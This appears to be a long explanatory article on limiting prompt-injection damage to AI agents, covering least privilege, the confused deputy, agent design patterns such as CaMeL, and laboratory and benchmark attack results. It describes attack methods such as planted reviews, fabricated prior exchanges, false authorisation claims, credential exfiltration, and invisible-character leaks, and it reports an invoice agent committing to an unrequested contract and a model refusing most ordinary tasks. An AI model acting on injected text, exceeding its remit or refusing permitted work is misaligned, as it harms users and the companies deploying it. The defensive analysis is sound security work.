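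Isolation is still useful even though models now resist most injections. In a test that Anthropic commissioned from Trajectory Labs, a third-party evaluator, none of 720 injection attempts succeeded against three of Anthropic's 2026 models running in auto mode. But the test covered only instructions hidden in material that the agent read. In an internal exercise in February 2026, a researcher emailed an Anthropic employee a prompt that looked like a routine task, and the employee pasted it into Claude Code. In 24 of 25 runs, Claude sent the employee's cloud credentials to an outside address. The model's defences are meant to detect departures from the user's request, but in this case the user had entered the malicious instructions. Egress filtering would have blocked the connection regardless of who wrote them.

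A sandbox and a well-trained model tend to fail for different reasons, so even a fallible sandbox can remove much of the risk that the model leaves. If, hypothetically, 2 percent of injections get past the model and the sandbox contains 90 percent of those, 2 in 1,000 injections do damage instead of 20. The reduction would be smaller if attackers who can beat the model are also better at beating the sandbox.

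The gain from sandboxing also depends on whether the company then expands the agent's access. Anthropic says that tight boundaries allow looser oversight, which is reasonable while that access stays the same. But if a company connects its payroll system because the agent is sandboxed, a single failure could do more damage than the unsandboxed agent could have done.

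## Reasoning from access: what a single injection can reach

The argument about the payroll system is based only on access. Engineers can look at what a component has permission to do and work out the worst that someone controlling it could achieve, without any record of past attacks. They had reasoned this way about ordinary programs for decades before anyone connected a language model to one.

In *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975), Saltzer and Schroeder listed eight principles for designing secure systems, on the grounds that nobody knew how to build one without flaws. One was least privilege, meant mainly to limit the damage from an accident or error. It also leaves fewer programs to check when someone misuses a privilege, and it helps designers decide where to put internal barriers.

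Another of the eight, fail-safe defaults, means that a program has no access until someone grants it. When a programmer forgets to grant a permission, something stops working and users complain, but nobody notices a forgotten ban until an attacker finds the gap, which is roughly what happened with the banned command options in IBM's issue assistant.

### The confused deputy

The term "confused deputy" comes from a story in *The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) that Hardy calls nearly true. Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers, let customers use a compiler, a program that translates source code into a form the computer can run. The compiler kept usage statistics in its own directory, so Tymshare had given it permission to write files there. Customers could name a file to receive debugging output, and one typed the name of Tymshare's billing file, which was in the same directory.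 The operating system checked that the compiler had permission to write there and let it overwrite the billing information.

The compiler had permission to change that file, although the customer did not. In Hardy's analysis, the compiler drew its authority from both the customer and Tymshare, and could not specify which authority applied to which file. Checking for the billing file's name would not have solved this, because the directory held other sensitive files and some people had good reason to write there. The code that wrote the debugging output had been correct until Tymshare gave the compiler its extra permission. Similarly, a help desk's lookup function can work properly for years with an account that reads every record, then become dangerous when a stranger's email can trigger it.

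Hardy's solution was the capability, an unforgeable reference that both identifies a resource and gives permission to use it. Customers would hand the compiler a capability for their output file instead of typing its name. A customer with no right to the billing file would not have a capability for it.

*A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security* (2026) describes an employee who has no access to the personnel database and asks a language model agent for everyone's salary. The agent looks up the salaries with its own account. An application can prevent this by checking the employee's permissions before each lookup.

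That check would not help if a personnel manager asked the agent to summarise a web page containing an instruction to collect the salaries, because the manager and the agent both have permission to read them. *Silent Egress* (2026) distinguishes this problem from a traditional confused deputy, where it is unclear which party the program is serving. The uncertainty with a language model is about what that party wanted, because the model cannot reliably separate the user's request from instructions in the page.

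### Assuming that the attacker holds the tools

In the December 2025 post for Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, David C therefore calls language models "inherently confusable". He doubts that developers will ever fully repair a model, as they can a compiler like Tymshare's. He advises them to assume that a successful injection is as bad as giving the attacker direct use of the model's tools, and to limit those tools with ordinary software whose rules do not depend on a model. He suggests that if a company cannot tolerate the remaining risk, the task may be a poor use for a language model.

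The help desk's lookup function uses the staff account, so in the worst case a stranger could read every customer's record. This estimate is deliberately pessimistic, since the model resists most attempts, and it does not estimate how often the maximum damage will occur. But an engineer can find that maximum by reading the configuration before any attack, and it does not change when an attacker invents a new wording.

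David C also compares prompt injection with SQL injection. Security researchers described SQL injection in the 1990s, and parameterised queries prevent it completely when developers use them. Yet attacks peaked around 2010, when many websites depended on SQL databases and few had protected them. Sony Pictures, LinkedIn and the Indian government were among the victims, according to The Record's *UK intelligence warns AI 'prompt injection' attacks might never go away*. David C writes that a decade of breaches led to better defaults and that SQL injection is now rare in websites. He fears a similar wave of breaches from prompt injection.

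The comparison with SQL injection is a good reason not to expect companies to protect themselves just because advice exists. It is weaker as a forecast, because it is only one precedent and the two problems are fixed differently. Each website's programmers had to rewrite their own queries, whereas a company like Anthropic or OpenAI can make a model harder to inject for all its customers at once. Each customer still has to correct its own permissions, though, much as each website had to correct its own queries.

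### A year of hostile emails

Suppose, to use invented figures, that the help desk holds records on 100,000 customers and receives 240 injection attempts a year, 1 percent of which succeed. The company should expect 2.4 successes a year, and the chance of at least one is 1 − 0.99²⁴⁰, or 91 percent. Switching to a model that is ten times harder to fool lowers the expected number to 0.24 and the chance of at least one to 21 percent.

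Now suppose each successful injection exposes every record the assistant can read. The company could leave the lookup function as it is, or have the application refuse more than ten lookups for any one email. The table gives the expected number of exposures a year, counting a record again each time it leaks.

| Injection success rate | All 100,000 records within reach | Ten records within reach |
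|---|---|---|
| 1% | 240,000 | 24 |
| 0.1% | 24,000 | 2.4 |

Expected exposures are the number of attempts multiplied by the success rate and the reach, so a tenfold cut in either the success rate or the reach would help equally. Limiting the lookups looks much better here because it cuts the reach by a factor of 10,000, while the new model cuts the success rate by a factor of only 10. This difference depends partly on the figures chosen, but the large cut in reach is realistic. Answering an email about a parcel requires one customer's record, so nearly all of the assistant's access is unnecessary for any single email.

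In principle, a better model could do as much as a limit of ten lookups by lowering the success rate of injections from 1 in 100 to 1 in a million, but that rate would be very hard to verify. Testers would need about three million attempts without a success to be 95 percent confident that the rate was that low, and their result would cover only the kinds of attack they had tried. An engineer can confirm the lookup limit by reading the code and trying an eleventh lookup.

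The averages also don't show how likely a leak is or how large it would be. With the original model and the ten-record limit, the company still has a 91 percent chance of a successful injection in a year, but each leak is small. With the better model and no limit, it has a 21 percent chance of losing its whole customer list that year. Many companies would prefer frequent small leaks, particularly if they have to notify everyone affected.

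The 91 and 21 percent figures assume that attempts are independent, but real attackers reuse what works. In the extreme case, the attacker repeats the first successful wording for the rest of the year, it works every time, and nobody notices. The attacker then succeeds about 150 times on average against the original model, instead of 2.4, and about 27 times against the better model, instead of 0.24. Making the model ten times harder to fool now reduces successes less than sixfold, because most of the damage comes after the first success. The ten-record limit still cuts each leak by the same factor, but 150 leaks of ten records add up to 1,500 records.

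A lack of independence between attempts can also make a success less likely. If all 240 emails contain the same text and the model resists it every time, the chance of a success is far below 91 percent. Monitoring is useful in either case because, as David C points out, attackers will probably have to refine an attack before it works. A company that investigates failed tool calls may therefore catch an attacker early.

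### Which safeguards limit which harms

Leaked records are only one possible harm. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026), a guide for companies, distinguishes what an agent can reach from its "effective blast radius", the harm that remains possible with security controls in place. The table applies that distinction to the help desk and similar integrations, assuming that an injection has succeeded and that each safeguard works as intended.

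| Harm | Sandbox | Network segmentation | Egress filtering | Least privilege |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attacker runs code on the host | Confines the code | Little effect on that machine | Can block remote control from outside | Limits what the code's account can do |
| Lateral movement | Can hide passwords and keys | Blocks most routes | Helps if it covers internal addresses | Limits which systems accept the account |
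| Data leaks to an unknown address | Leaves fewer files to leak | Little effect | Blocks the connection | Leaves less data to leak |
| Data leaks through an approved address | Leaves fewer files to leak | No effect | Little effect | Leaves less data to leak |
| Misuse of a permitted tool | No effect | No effect | No effect | Narrows what the tool can do |
| False answer | No effect | No effect | No effect | Little effect |

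Isolation helps least in the last three rows, where the attacker uses access that the product needs. In *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues (2025) describe an assistant that answers questions by querying a database and then running Python code to analyse the results. They recommend sandboxing the Python code, and judge that this would not make the assistant less useful. But the sandbox would not stop information from the database leaking through the charts and answers the assistant is meant to produce.

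Having a person approve outgoing messages gives only partial protection. OpenAI describes an assistant that reads customers' cases and drafts replies, much like the help desk. The approver can stop a bad reply, but the assistant has already read the sensitive record, which could still leak through another permitted route. OpenAI therefore advises companies to limit both what the assistant reads and what it can send.

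Least privilege also has limits, because permissions can specify an action more easily than its purpose. In an example from OpenAI, an agent that processes invoices finds that the company's subscription to a document-signing service is about to lapse, and tries to pay for a renewal so that it can keep working. The supplier and the amount may be within its limits, but renewing commits the company to a contract that nobody asked the agent to make. An attacker could exploit the same gap by injecting a request for a payment that satisfies every rule.

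None of the four safeguards does much to prevent false answers, because the help desk assistant needs only its permission to reply to give one. For example, a malicious delivery note in the database could make it tell a customer to call a fraudster about an unpaid fee. The company could have staff check the replies, or restrict the assistant to approved wording for anything involving money.

### Removing one ingredient

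*The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (Willison, 2025) offers software developers and users a quick way to recognise dangerous combinations of access. They look for an agent that has private data, exposure to text that an attacker could have written, and a way to communicate with the outside. An attacker can use an agent with all three to steal the data. Removing any one of them prevents this theft, because the attacker then has no private data to steal, no way to redirect the agent, or no way to get the data out.

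The help desk has all three, since it reads customer records and strangers' emails and sends replies. In other products, outside communication is easy to overlook because an agent can send data by requesting a web address, loading an image or showing the user a link to click. Willison reports that vendors usually fixed such flaws by closing the route the data had taken. He is sceptical of products that claim to detect 95 percent of attacks, a rate he considers a failing grade in web security. Such a filter would let 12 of the 240 attempts in the example through to the model.

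Vendors can check for the combination in their own products, but they can do little about combinations that users create. Tools built on the Model Context Protocol are designed to be combined, so a user might connect a private document store from one supplier to a web browser from another, each of which could be reasonably safe alone.

The trifecta covers only data theft. Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) extends it to other kinds of damage. Until developers can reliably detect and refuse prompt injection, Meta wants an agent to have no more than two of three properties in a session: it processes untrustworthy input, it can access private data or sensitive systems, and it can change something or communicate externally. If a task needs all three, the agent needs human supervision or some other reliable check.

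Meta gives three options for an assistant that manages someone's email. The assistant could read messages only from trusted senders, such as close friends, which keeps out most attackers' text. It could work in a test environment with no real data. Or it could read everything but send new messages only to trusted recipients, or after a person has checked them. An assistant for a customer help desk has fewer options because it has to read and answer strangers' emails. It also usually needs their records, so under Meta's rule a person would have to check its replies. Meta acknowledges that people may confirm a warning without reading it, and most of the paid testers in Anthropic's experiment approved a dangerous command.

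In *New prompt injection papers*, Willison (2025) welcomed Meta's rule because it covers tools that change things as well as tools that leak data. He later added that the rule has a flaw, because untrusted input combined with the power to change things can be harmful even without private data. The Twitter bot that users took over in 2022 is a mild example. It had no private data worth stealing and would have satisfied the rule, yet strangers could still make it post threats. Meta presents the rule as a supplement to least privilege and does not intend it to prevent false answers.

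Under another approach, a model's privileges drop to those of whoever wrote the text it is reading. David C credits this wording to an exchange between Willison and Baibhav Bista on X. The approach comes close to Hardy's solution because the application stops using the company's authority for a stranger's request. A help desk that followed it would need better proof of identity than an email's From address, which a sender can forge.

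The rule severely restricts an agent that reads text from many people. If it summarises an inbox with messages from fifty senders, it may do only what all fifty are entitled to do, which is probably almost nothing. According to The Record, the person who proposed the rule accepted that it would "massively limit the capabilities of AI agents".

### Designs that keep hostile text away from decisions

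Beurer-Kellner and colleagues look for ways to keep an agent useful under a similar restriction. Their guiding principle is that untrusted text must be unable to trigger any harmful action once an agent has read it. They describe six designs that achieve this to different degrees.

The strictest design is the action selector, in which the model turns a request into one of a fixed set of actions and never sees the results. A furniture shop's chatbot might do little more than send a link to the customer's last order or to the page for changing a password. An injection can at most make the model choose the wrong action from the list. But the developers have to foresee every useful request, so the product loses much of the flexibility that made a language model attractive.

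In the plan-then-execute design, the model chooses its tool calls before it reads any untrusted text. If a user asks an assistant to send today's schedule to the boss, the plan is to read the calendar and then email the boss. A hostile calendar entry cannot add a step or a recipient, though it can change what the email says. In a variant called code-then-execute, which the research system CaMeL uses, the model writes the plan as a short program.

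The dual-model design, which Willison first proposed in 2023, splits the work between a model that can use tools but never reads untrusted text and a quarantined model that reads that text but has no tools. If the quarantined model finds an email address in a document, ordinary software stores it under a label. The tool-using model can then tell the software to send a message to the labelled address without seeing the address itself, so instructions hidden in the document never reach that model. An attacker may still get the quarantined model to pick the wrong address.

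A simpler version, map-reduce, suits large numbers of documents. For example, an agent that has to find this month's invoices and email them to the accounts department gives each file to a separate model that can answer only yes or no. An injection in one file can cause that file to be counted as an invoice, but it can't make the agent open other files or send them to someone else.

Context minimisation deals with hostile requests from the user. A customer might ask a car dealer's chatbot for a quote and add an instruction to give a huge discount. The application turns the request into a database query, then deletes the customer's words, so the demand for a discount is not in the model's context when it writes the quote.

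The help desk could combine several of these designs. A quarantined model would reduce each email to a type of request and an order number. Ordinary code would check that the order belonged to the sender, and another model would write the reply from the order record without seeing the email. A hostile email could then cause little more than an irrelevant answer. A hostile delivery note in the record could still affect the reply, so the application would also need to withhold from that model any free text the reply doesn't require.

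Beurer-Kellner and colleagues analysed ten kinds of application rather than attacking finished products. Their argument can therefore establish that a correctly built system has no path from hostile text to a given action, but not that developers will build it correctly. The analysis also gives a rough idea of how much each design would reduce usefulness. The researchers expect a fixed plan to make an email assistant only slightly less useful, because its steps rarely need to depend on the content of the messages. The safest design they consider for a coding agent would be a serious handicap, because the agent would see only formal descriptions of outside code, without explanations or examples.

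They also recommend ordinary restrictions for agents of any design. One is to replace powerful general commands with narrow ones. For example, an agent would get a tool that only searches for files instead of the standard file-finding command, which can also run programs. That substitution would have closed one of the routes IBM's testers used.

### When an assistant needs wide access

One objection to restricting access is that it removes the benefit along with the risk, since people want assistants because they can do many things. Parkinson and colleagues acknowledge that permissions wide enough for all of a general-purpose agent's tasks will often be too wide for any one of them, while narrow permissions lead to constant approval prompts. OpenAI adds that controls that obstruct legitimate work can push people towards tools their company does not supervise, where they may have less protection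 than before.

An assistant needs less access for one task than it needs over a year, and much of the objection comes from confusing the two. The help desk will eventually need every customer's record, but only one or two for each email. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) separates several levels at which a developer can apply least privilege: which tools the model sees, whether the current step may use one, which customer or recipient it may name, how much data comes back, and how much authority the agent passes to a helper. A lookup tool can therefore remain available all day while the application checks the customer on each call and removes payment details from the result.

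Luo, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *PRISM*, tested how far software could make such cuts automatically. Their system removes tools in a sandbox and checks whether the agent can still finish the task. It then groups similar tasks into roles and gives each role only a small set of tools. Across 325 tasks and 160 tools, it cut the number of tools per role by 78.3 percent. With full access, an attacker who took over one tool could in the worst case reach all the high-risk tools, such as those that send data or make irreversible changes. After the cuts, that share fell to 15.9 percent. The researchers calculated these shares from a map of how one tool's output can feed another, so the results measure reach and not the success of real attacks.

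With the reduced tools, the agents completed 78.2 percent of the tasks and failed 21.8 percent. The restrictions caused only some of the failures, since others would have happened with every tool available. The tests used older models, such as GPT-4o, and newer ones would probably complete more.

Defences that restrict an agent's access to a similar degree can reduce its usefulness by different amounts. *Ajar* (2026) measured five defences on AgentDojo, a set of simulated tasks for testing agents' security. Two left almost the same amount of unnecessary access open, but the share of ordinary tasks the agent completed differed by 37 percentage points between them. A company that finds one restricted agent frustrating therefore can't conclude that restriction itself is to blame. *Authorization Architectures* notes that researchers haven't agreed on how to evaluate such mechanisms, and proposes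 counting wrongly refused actions, delays and the burden on users as well as attacks prevented.

For agents whose needs change from hour to hour, Parkinson and colleagues propose lending access instead of granting it permanently. The agent would start with a small set of permissions and spend from a budget to borrow others for a limited time. More powerful permissions would cost more, and the agent could see the prices while planning. The system would also enforce Meta's rule of two. Because a model retains what it has read, a session would still count as holding private data after its permission to read that data had expired. The proposal includes a worked illustration, but nobody has yet tested how well agents would plan around the prices.

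Some useful tasks remain hard to protect under any of these schemes. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues give the example of an email assistant that answers a message by finding the requested information in the user's recent mail. The sender writes the request and receives a reply drawn from private messages. A fixed plan would prevent the assistant from writing to anyone else, but a hidden instruction could still make it search for something confidential and encode it in the reply with invisible characters, which even a user who reads the draft carefully might not see. The developer can remove invisible characters and limit the search to one project's messages, which makes the theft harder and the loss smaller. Some risk will remain as long as the assistant does this task, and whether that risk is acceptable depends mostly on what else is in the mailbox.

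## Laboratory attacks on applications built around language models

An assistant's access determines the worst an attacker could do after hijacking it, but how often an attacker gets that far also depends on the model. Researchers can measure the effects of the application and the model by attacking an application they have built and changing one part at a time. Pedro and colleagues tested different protections with the same model, and Tsigkopoulos and Ntantogian later tested different models in the same application.

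### One ticket website and seven models

TicketOracle is a small concert website that Tsigkopoulos and Ntantogian built to be attacked. Its assistant answers questions about prices, venues and reviews using a single tool, which fetches the page at a given web address and returns its text. The same server runs an administrative service that lists users' addresses and phone numbers and can delete accounts. The service accepts requests only from the server itself, so an outsider can't contact it directly, but the assistant's tool can because it runs on that server. Getting a server to make a request the attacker could not make directly is called server-side request forgery.

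In four of the five attacks, the attacker typed into the chat, for instance claiming to have special authorisation. The goals were to find out whether a service was running on a given port (a numbered connection point on the server), read the user records, change data (for example, by deleting an account), and make a similar change through a page that returns an empty reply. In the fifth, the attacker hid an instruction in a concert review, and an ordinary visitor later asked the assistant what people thought of the concert. Each attack was run ten times against each model in April 2026, and the table gives the number of successes.

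| Model | Probe a port | Read user records | Change data | Change data, empty reply | Planted review | Planted review, stricter prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 6 | 10 |
| Qwen3 Coder 480B | 9 | 10 | 10 | 7 | 0 | 0 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 7 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-oss 120B | 3 | 0 | 10 | 0 | 5 | 0 |
| Gemini 3 Pro Preview | 0 | 7 | 10 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
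| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Because the website was the same for every model, Tsigkopoulos and Ntantogian attribute the flaw to the application and the likelihood of exploitation to the model. Combining a tool that fetches any address with an administrative service that trusts any request from its own server is a mistake whichever model the developer connects. The direct attacks support this view particularly well. In those attacks, the model was following instructions from its intended user and had no reliable way to determine which pages that user was allowed to see, so only the application could have checked.

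A model's behaviour was also hard to predict from one attack to the next. Gemini changed data in all ten attempts when the page returned a confirmation, and in none when it returned nothing. The ten attempts ran consecutively in one conversation, so they are weaker evidence than ten separate tests. Claude's refusals grew shorter as the same request was repeated, which suggests that its earlier answers influenced the later ones.

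In the stricter prompt, the researchers gave the model a list of permitted addresses and told it to refuse all others. This stopped every direct attack on every model. They then rewrote the planted review to include a claim that the list had been extended, and Llama followed it every time. The researchers conclude that the stricter prompt made the attack on Llama more effective, but they had also changed the review, so its new wording may be the reason. The list existed only as text in the prompt, so the tool would still fetch any address the model gave it.

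Replacing Llama with Claude Opus 4.6 reduced the number of successful attacks to zero. Replacing the tool with one that accepts only the name of a concert should have done the same, because the assistant could then no longer request the administrative page. The results therefore can't be used to assign percentages of blame. But Claude was tested on a few wordings, ten times each, while the restricted tool would block any wording as long as its code was correct. Tsigkopoulos and Ntantogian recommend such a tool, a login for the administrative service, and network rules that block requests to internal addresses, but they tested none of these. Segmentation between machines would not have helped, since the assistant and the administrative service ran on the same server.

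### A chatbot with full rights over a database

In 2023 experiments, Pedro and colleagues came closer to testing how much the application contributes to these attacks. They built a job-advert website whose chatbot used LangChain and GPT-3.5 to turn questions into SQL queries. The chatbot's database account could read and change every table.

Three of their seven attacks were plain requests to delete a table, change someone's phone number or list all the users. The researchers then told the model never to change data and never to show one user another user's records. They got around the ban on changes by adding a made-up exchange in which the forbidden command had already succeeded, and around the privacy rule by claiming to be the other user. In the last two attacks, they hid instructions in a job advert. One made the chatbot tell other visitors that there were no vacancies. The other made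 it replace a user's email address with the attacker's and then answer the visitor's question normally. The changed address would let the attacker take over the account.

Every attack worked in all 30 attempts except the false report of no vacancies, which worked 60 percent of the time on a version of the chatbot that could run several queries per question. The researchers also tried six other models, two of which were too unreliable to run that version. GPT-4 was the most resistant. Attacking it required more elaborate texts, and the researchers could not reproduce the account takeover on it.

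They then repeated the attacks on an online bookshop, still with GPT-3.5, and tried four defences. A read-only database account stopped four of the seven attacks, including the account takeover. It did not stop the chatbot from showing one customer another's records, because the chatbot needed to read that table. To prevent this, they wrote software that changed each query to cover only the current user's rows, which took about two milliseconds. Loading the user's own data into the prompt in advance also prevented the leak. The attack that produced a false answer got past all three. Only a second model that inspected the query results detected it, and an attacker might use prompt injection against that model too.

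Two ordinary database protections reduced the successful attacks from seven to one, and the remaining attack could only produce a false answer. The argument from reach predicts this result. Other companies cannot expect the same reduction, because the same researchers chose both the attacks and the defences, but this is one of the few experiments in which only the application's protections changed.

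### How far better models have come

Newer models resist many of the attacks that worked in 2023. Tsigkopoulos and Ntantogian tried techniques similar to those of Pedro and colleagues on the newer models in their study, and none worked. A company gets this protection just by switching models, and the protection extends to false answers, which isolation hardly affects.

*AgentDojo* (2024) introduced a widely used test of resistance to prompt injection. It simulates an office, a bank, a travel service and the messaging service Slack, and gives an agent 97 ordinary tasks to do in them. The attacker's text appears where an outsider's text naturally would, such as in an email or a file. According to *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026), software then checks whether the agent carried out the attacker's goal, such as sending an email or moving money.

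In *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) adapted these tasks for groups of agents that share the work and ran 949 attacks on each of five models. Without any added defence, 36.1 percent of attacks succeeded against GPT-4.1 and 24.6 percent against Gemini 2.5 Pro. Among newer models, the rate was 1.5 percent for Claude Fable 5 and zero for GPT-5.5.

A model can follow few injections for reasons other than good security. The weakest model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, followed only 2.1 percent of them, but it also completed only 28 percent of the ordinary tasks, so it may often have failed at the attacker's tasks too. Claude Fable 5 refused 52 of the 97 ordinary tasks even when nobody was attacking it, and an agent that refuses to start a task can't be hijacked partway through. Peters-Gill and colleagues suspect that the model recognised the setting as a security test.

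These tests also used attack texts fixed in advance, but a real attacker can keep trying, so the next table includes tests with repeated attempts. The figures for Claude Opus 4.5 are Anthropic's, as cited in *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (Narisetty, Kore and colleagues, 2026). Those for Opus 4.8 and Opus 5 come from The Decoder's report on Opus 5.

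| Model | Type of attack | Attempts | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | Fixed texts, groups of agents | 1 | 0% |
| Claude Fable 5 | Fixed texts, groups of agents | 1 | 1.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Gray Swan's adaptive test | 1 | 4.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Gray Swan's adaptive test | 10 | 33.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Gray Swan's adaptive test | 100 | 63.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Gray Swan's general test | 15 | 5.5% |
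| Claude Opus 5 | Gray Swan's general test | 15 | 2.0% |

The tests differ, so the rows don't form an exact ranking, but the improvement since Opus 4.5 is probably large. Opus 4.5's failure rate rose with repeated attempts, but more slowly than Narisetty and colleagues suggest when they describe it as climbing towards certainty. If every attempt had the same independent 4.7 percent chance of success, attackers would have succeeded 38 percent of the time within ten attempts and 99 percent within a hundred. The actual rates were lower, so some situations must have been much harder to attack than others. Repeated attempts still raised the attackers' success rate more than thirteenfold.

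### Attackers who adapt to the defence

Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) give the strongest reason to distrust tests with fixed attack texts in *The Attacker Moves Second*. The researchers, several of them from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, attacked 12 published defences, most with reported attack success rates near zero. Their programs proposed an attack text, tried it, scored the result and used the score to write a better text. More than 500 people also took part in an attack competition.

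Most of the defences failed more than 90 percent of the time. Two of them adjust the prompt, one by marking off text according to its source and the other by repeating the user's request after the untrusted text. In the standard AgentDojo test, fixed attacks succeeded against these two as little as 1 percent of the time, and adaptive attacks more than 95 percent of the time. Against Meta SecAlign, a model trained to ignore injected instructions, the success rate rose from 2 percent with fixed attacks to 96 percent with adaptive ones. Of four filters meant to detect malicious text, three failed more than 90 percent of the time and the fourth 71 percent. Many of the successful texts looked harmless, for example presenting the attacker's task as company policy or as a step the agent had to complete before it could do what the user wanted.

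Unlike a stranger emailing a help desk, these attackers had plenty of computing power and, when attacking filters, could see how confident the filter was in each decision. The results therefore show that a determined attacker can find a way through, but they don't measure how often ordinary attackers will. Nasr and colleagues consider filters useful against unsophisticated attacks, and their work predates the most resistant models of 2026. Its main lesson is that a near-zero success rate for a fixed set of attacks was almost no evidence of how these defences would hold up against someone trying to beat them.

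All 12 defences work by changing what the model reads, how it was trained, or how software detects an attack. None limits what the agent can do after an attack succeeds. *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (Deep, Emmons and colleagues, 2026) compared defences inside and outside the model, using Gemini 2.5 Pro throughout. The researchers put three secrets in the model's prompt and had an adaptive attacker try to extract them. Five defences that relied on a model each failed within 300 rounds of ten attempts. A filter in the application's code, which blocked any reply containing text from the prompt, let no secrets through in 15,000 attempts.

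That zero is limited evidence that the filter works, because the researchers counted a leak only when a reply contained a secret, the assistant's name or a long phrase from the prompt exactly as written. The filter blocked almost the same things, so a reply that spelled a password backwards would have passed it without being counted as a leak. Most of the researchers work for Swept AI, which sells tools for checking such defences. They advise keeping secrets out of prompts where possible, which is safer than any filter because the model then has no secret to leak.

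### CaMeL: choosing the actions before reading the text

Debenedetti, Shumailov and colleagues introduced CaMeL in 2025. It combines two of the designs that Beurer-Kellner and colleagues describe. A planning model that never sees outside text writes the agent's actions as a short program, and a separate model with no tools reads the outside text. CaMeL runs the program in its own interpreter, which records where each piece of data came from and who may read it, and can check these records before every tool call.

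If the program contains a choice, such as replying only when a document mentions a deadline, hostile text can influence which branch runs but can't add a new one.

According to Narisetty and colleagues, CaMeL completed 77 percent of AgentDojo's tasks under attack, compared with 84 percent for an undefended agent, and none of the attacks it was designed to stop succeeded. It used nearly three times as many tokens as the undefended agent. CaMeL's developers do not claim that it prevents misleading summaries. They also demonstrated two ways private information could leak through the program's behaviour, such as whether it stops with an error.

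Peters-Gill and colleagues ran the same 949 attacks with and without CaMeL. Putting CaMeL around every agent cut the success rate against GPT-4.1 from 36.1 to 0.5 percent, and against Gemini 2.5 Pro from 24.6 to 0.4 percent. Replacing GPT-4.1 with GPT-5.5, without CaMeL, cut the rate to zero. Against fixed attacks, switching to a better model worked about as well as adopting CaMeL's safer design.

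All the attacks that still worked exploited the point where one agent gave instructions to another. In a separate demonstration, the user asked for a summary of job applicants to be sent to a colleague on Slack, and the applicants' database contained a hidden instruction. The coordinating agent never acted on that instruction, but it pasted the summary into its request to the agent that sends messages. That agent treated the whole request as coming from its user and emailed the applicants' details to an outside address. Each agent had followed CaMeL's rules. When the researchers made the agents pass instructions and data separately, none of the 949 attacks succeeded against any of the five models.

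### Tasks that cannot be planned in advance

CaMeL has to write its program before any results are available, and this makes it fail some tasks. On a set of industrial maintenance tasks, Peters-Gill and colleagues found that it lowered the completion rate by an average of 21.6 percentage points across the five models. The agents often failed because a result required a step that the program did not include. The drop was smaller for the two strongest models, at 13.4 points, probably because they write better programs.

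Li, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *AgentDyn*, argue that AgentDojo reveals little of this drawback because only six of its 97 tasks require the agent to change its plan along the way. They wrote 60 tasks that all require such changes. For instance, an agent buying something might find that the checkout page requires it to log in first, which is an instruction from an outside source that the agent has to follow to finish the task.

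With each of four models, CaMeL stopped every attack on these tasks but completed none of the tasks. Progent checks each tool call against rules that a model writes and updates as the work proceeds. With GPT-4o, it cut the success rate of attacks from 37.8 to 1.7 percent, but when there was no attack, the share of tasks completed fell from 53 to 7 percent. DRIFT starts with a plan and allows changes to it after checking them. It completed 30 percent of the tasks, and 0.8 percent of attacks succeeded.

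A system that can't replan is bound to fail on a set of tasks that all need replanning, while AgentDojo's tasks suit it. Most companies' tasks will fall in between. A help desk that looks up parcels could probably work with a fixed plan, but an assistant that shops on unfamiliar websites could not. The tests also used older models, which may exaggerate the losses for Progent and DRIFT, but even a better planner would not know what an unfamiliar website will require.

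Li and colleagues favoured Meta SecAlign as a practical compromise. It completed 55 percent of the tasks, and 9 percent of attacks against it succeeded. But they tested it with only a simple fixed attack, and Nasr and colleagues broke the same model 96 percent of the time with adaptive attacks. A company that relied only on Li and colleagues' results might choose a defence that a determined attacker can defeat almost every time.

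### Adaptive attacks on restrictions outside the model

Defences outside the model might also look better in fixed tests than they are. Narisetty and colleagues point out that nobody has tested them against a standard, independent set of adaptive attacks, and they began such testing with Progent. Progent's weak point is the model that writes its rules, so they disguised the attacker's action as a routine, pre-approved step, hoping that this model would permit it.

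In three runs of a selection of AgentDojo's tasks with Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, an average of 25.8 percent of ordinary attacks succeeded without a defence and 4.2 percent with Progent. The adaptive attack succeeded only 2.6 percent of the time. Progent also reduced the share of tasks completed under attack from 45 to 27 percent and needed about 15 times as many model calls per task.

The researchers are rightly cautious about this result. The disguised instruction may have been too mild to work even on an agent without Progent. They did not test this, so the 2.6 percent could reflect a strong defence or a weak attack. They also tried only one adaptive attack, written by hand, while Nasr and colleagues used automated searches and hundreds of people. An attack that uses only permitted tools remains untested, and is arguably the more important case, because no rule about which tools the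 agent may call would block it.

Fixed rules should still hold up better than filters, because an attacker can't get around them by rewording the attack. The attacker has to find a bug in the code or a harmful use of what the rules allow. Progent loses part of this advantage because it lets a model rewrite its rules.

All these restrictions are forms of least privilege, applied to database accounts, tool calls or the flow of data. None of the experiments compared the same attacks on the same model with and without a sandbox, network segmentation or an egress filter, so they do not measure the effect of isolation itself. TicketOracle would be an easy place to run this comparison because its code is public. Blocking the assistant's requests to internal addresses would show how many of Llama's successes depended on the open network.

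## Attacks on products in use, 2025 and 2026

Attacks on commercial products come somewhat closer than the laboratory experiments to showing what isolation does, although they weren't designed to test it. Researchers got past the defences of Microsoft 365 Copilot at least four times in 2025 and 2026, and one of those attacks had to start inside a sandbox with no internet access. These were demonstrations with no reported victims. Criminals did real damage in two other cases. They took over Instagram accounts through Meta's support assistant in May 2026, and in October they stole about $6.3 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance, partly by using one of its internal AI tools.

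### One email to Copilot

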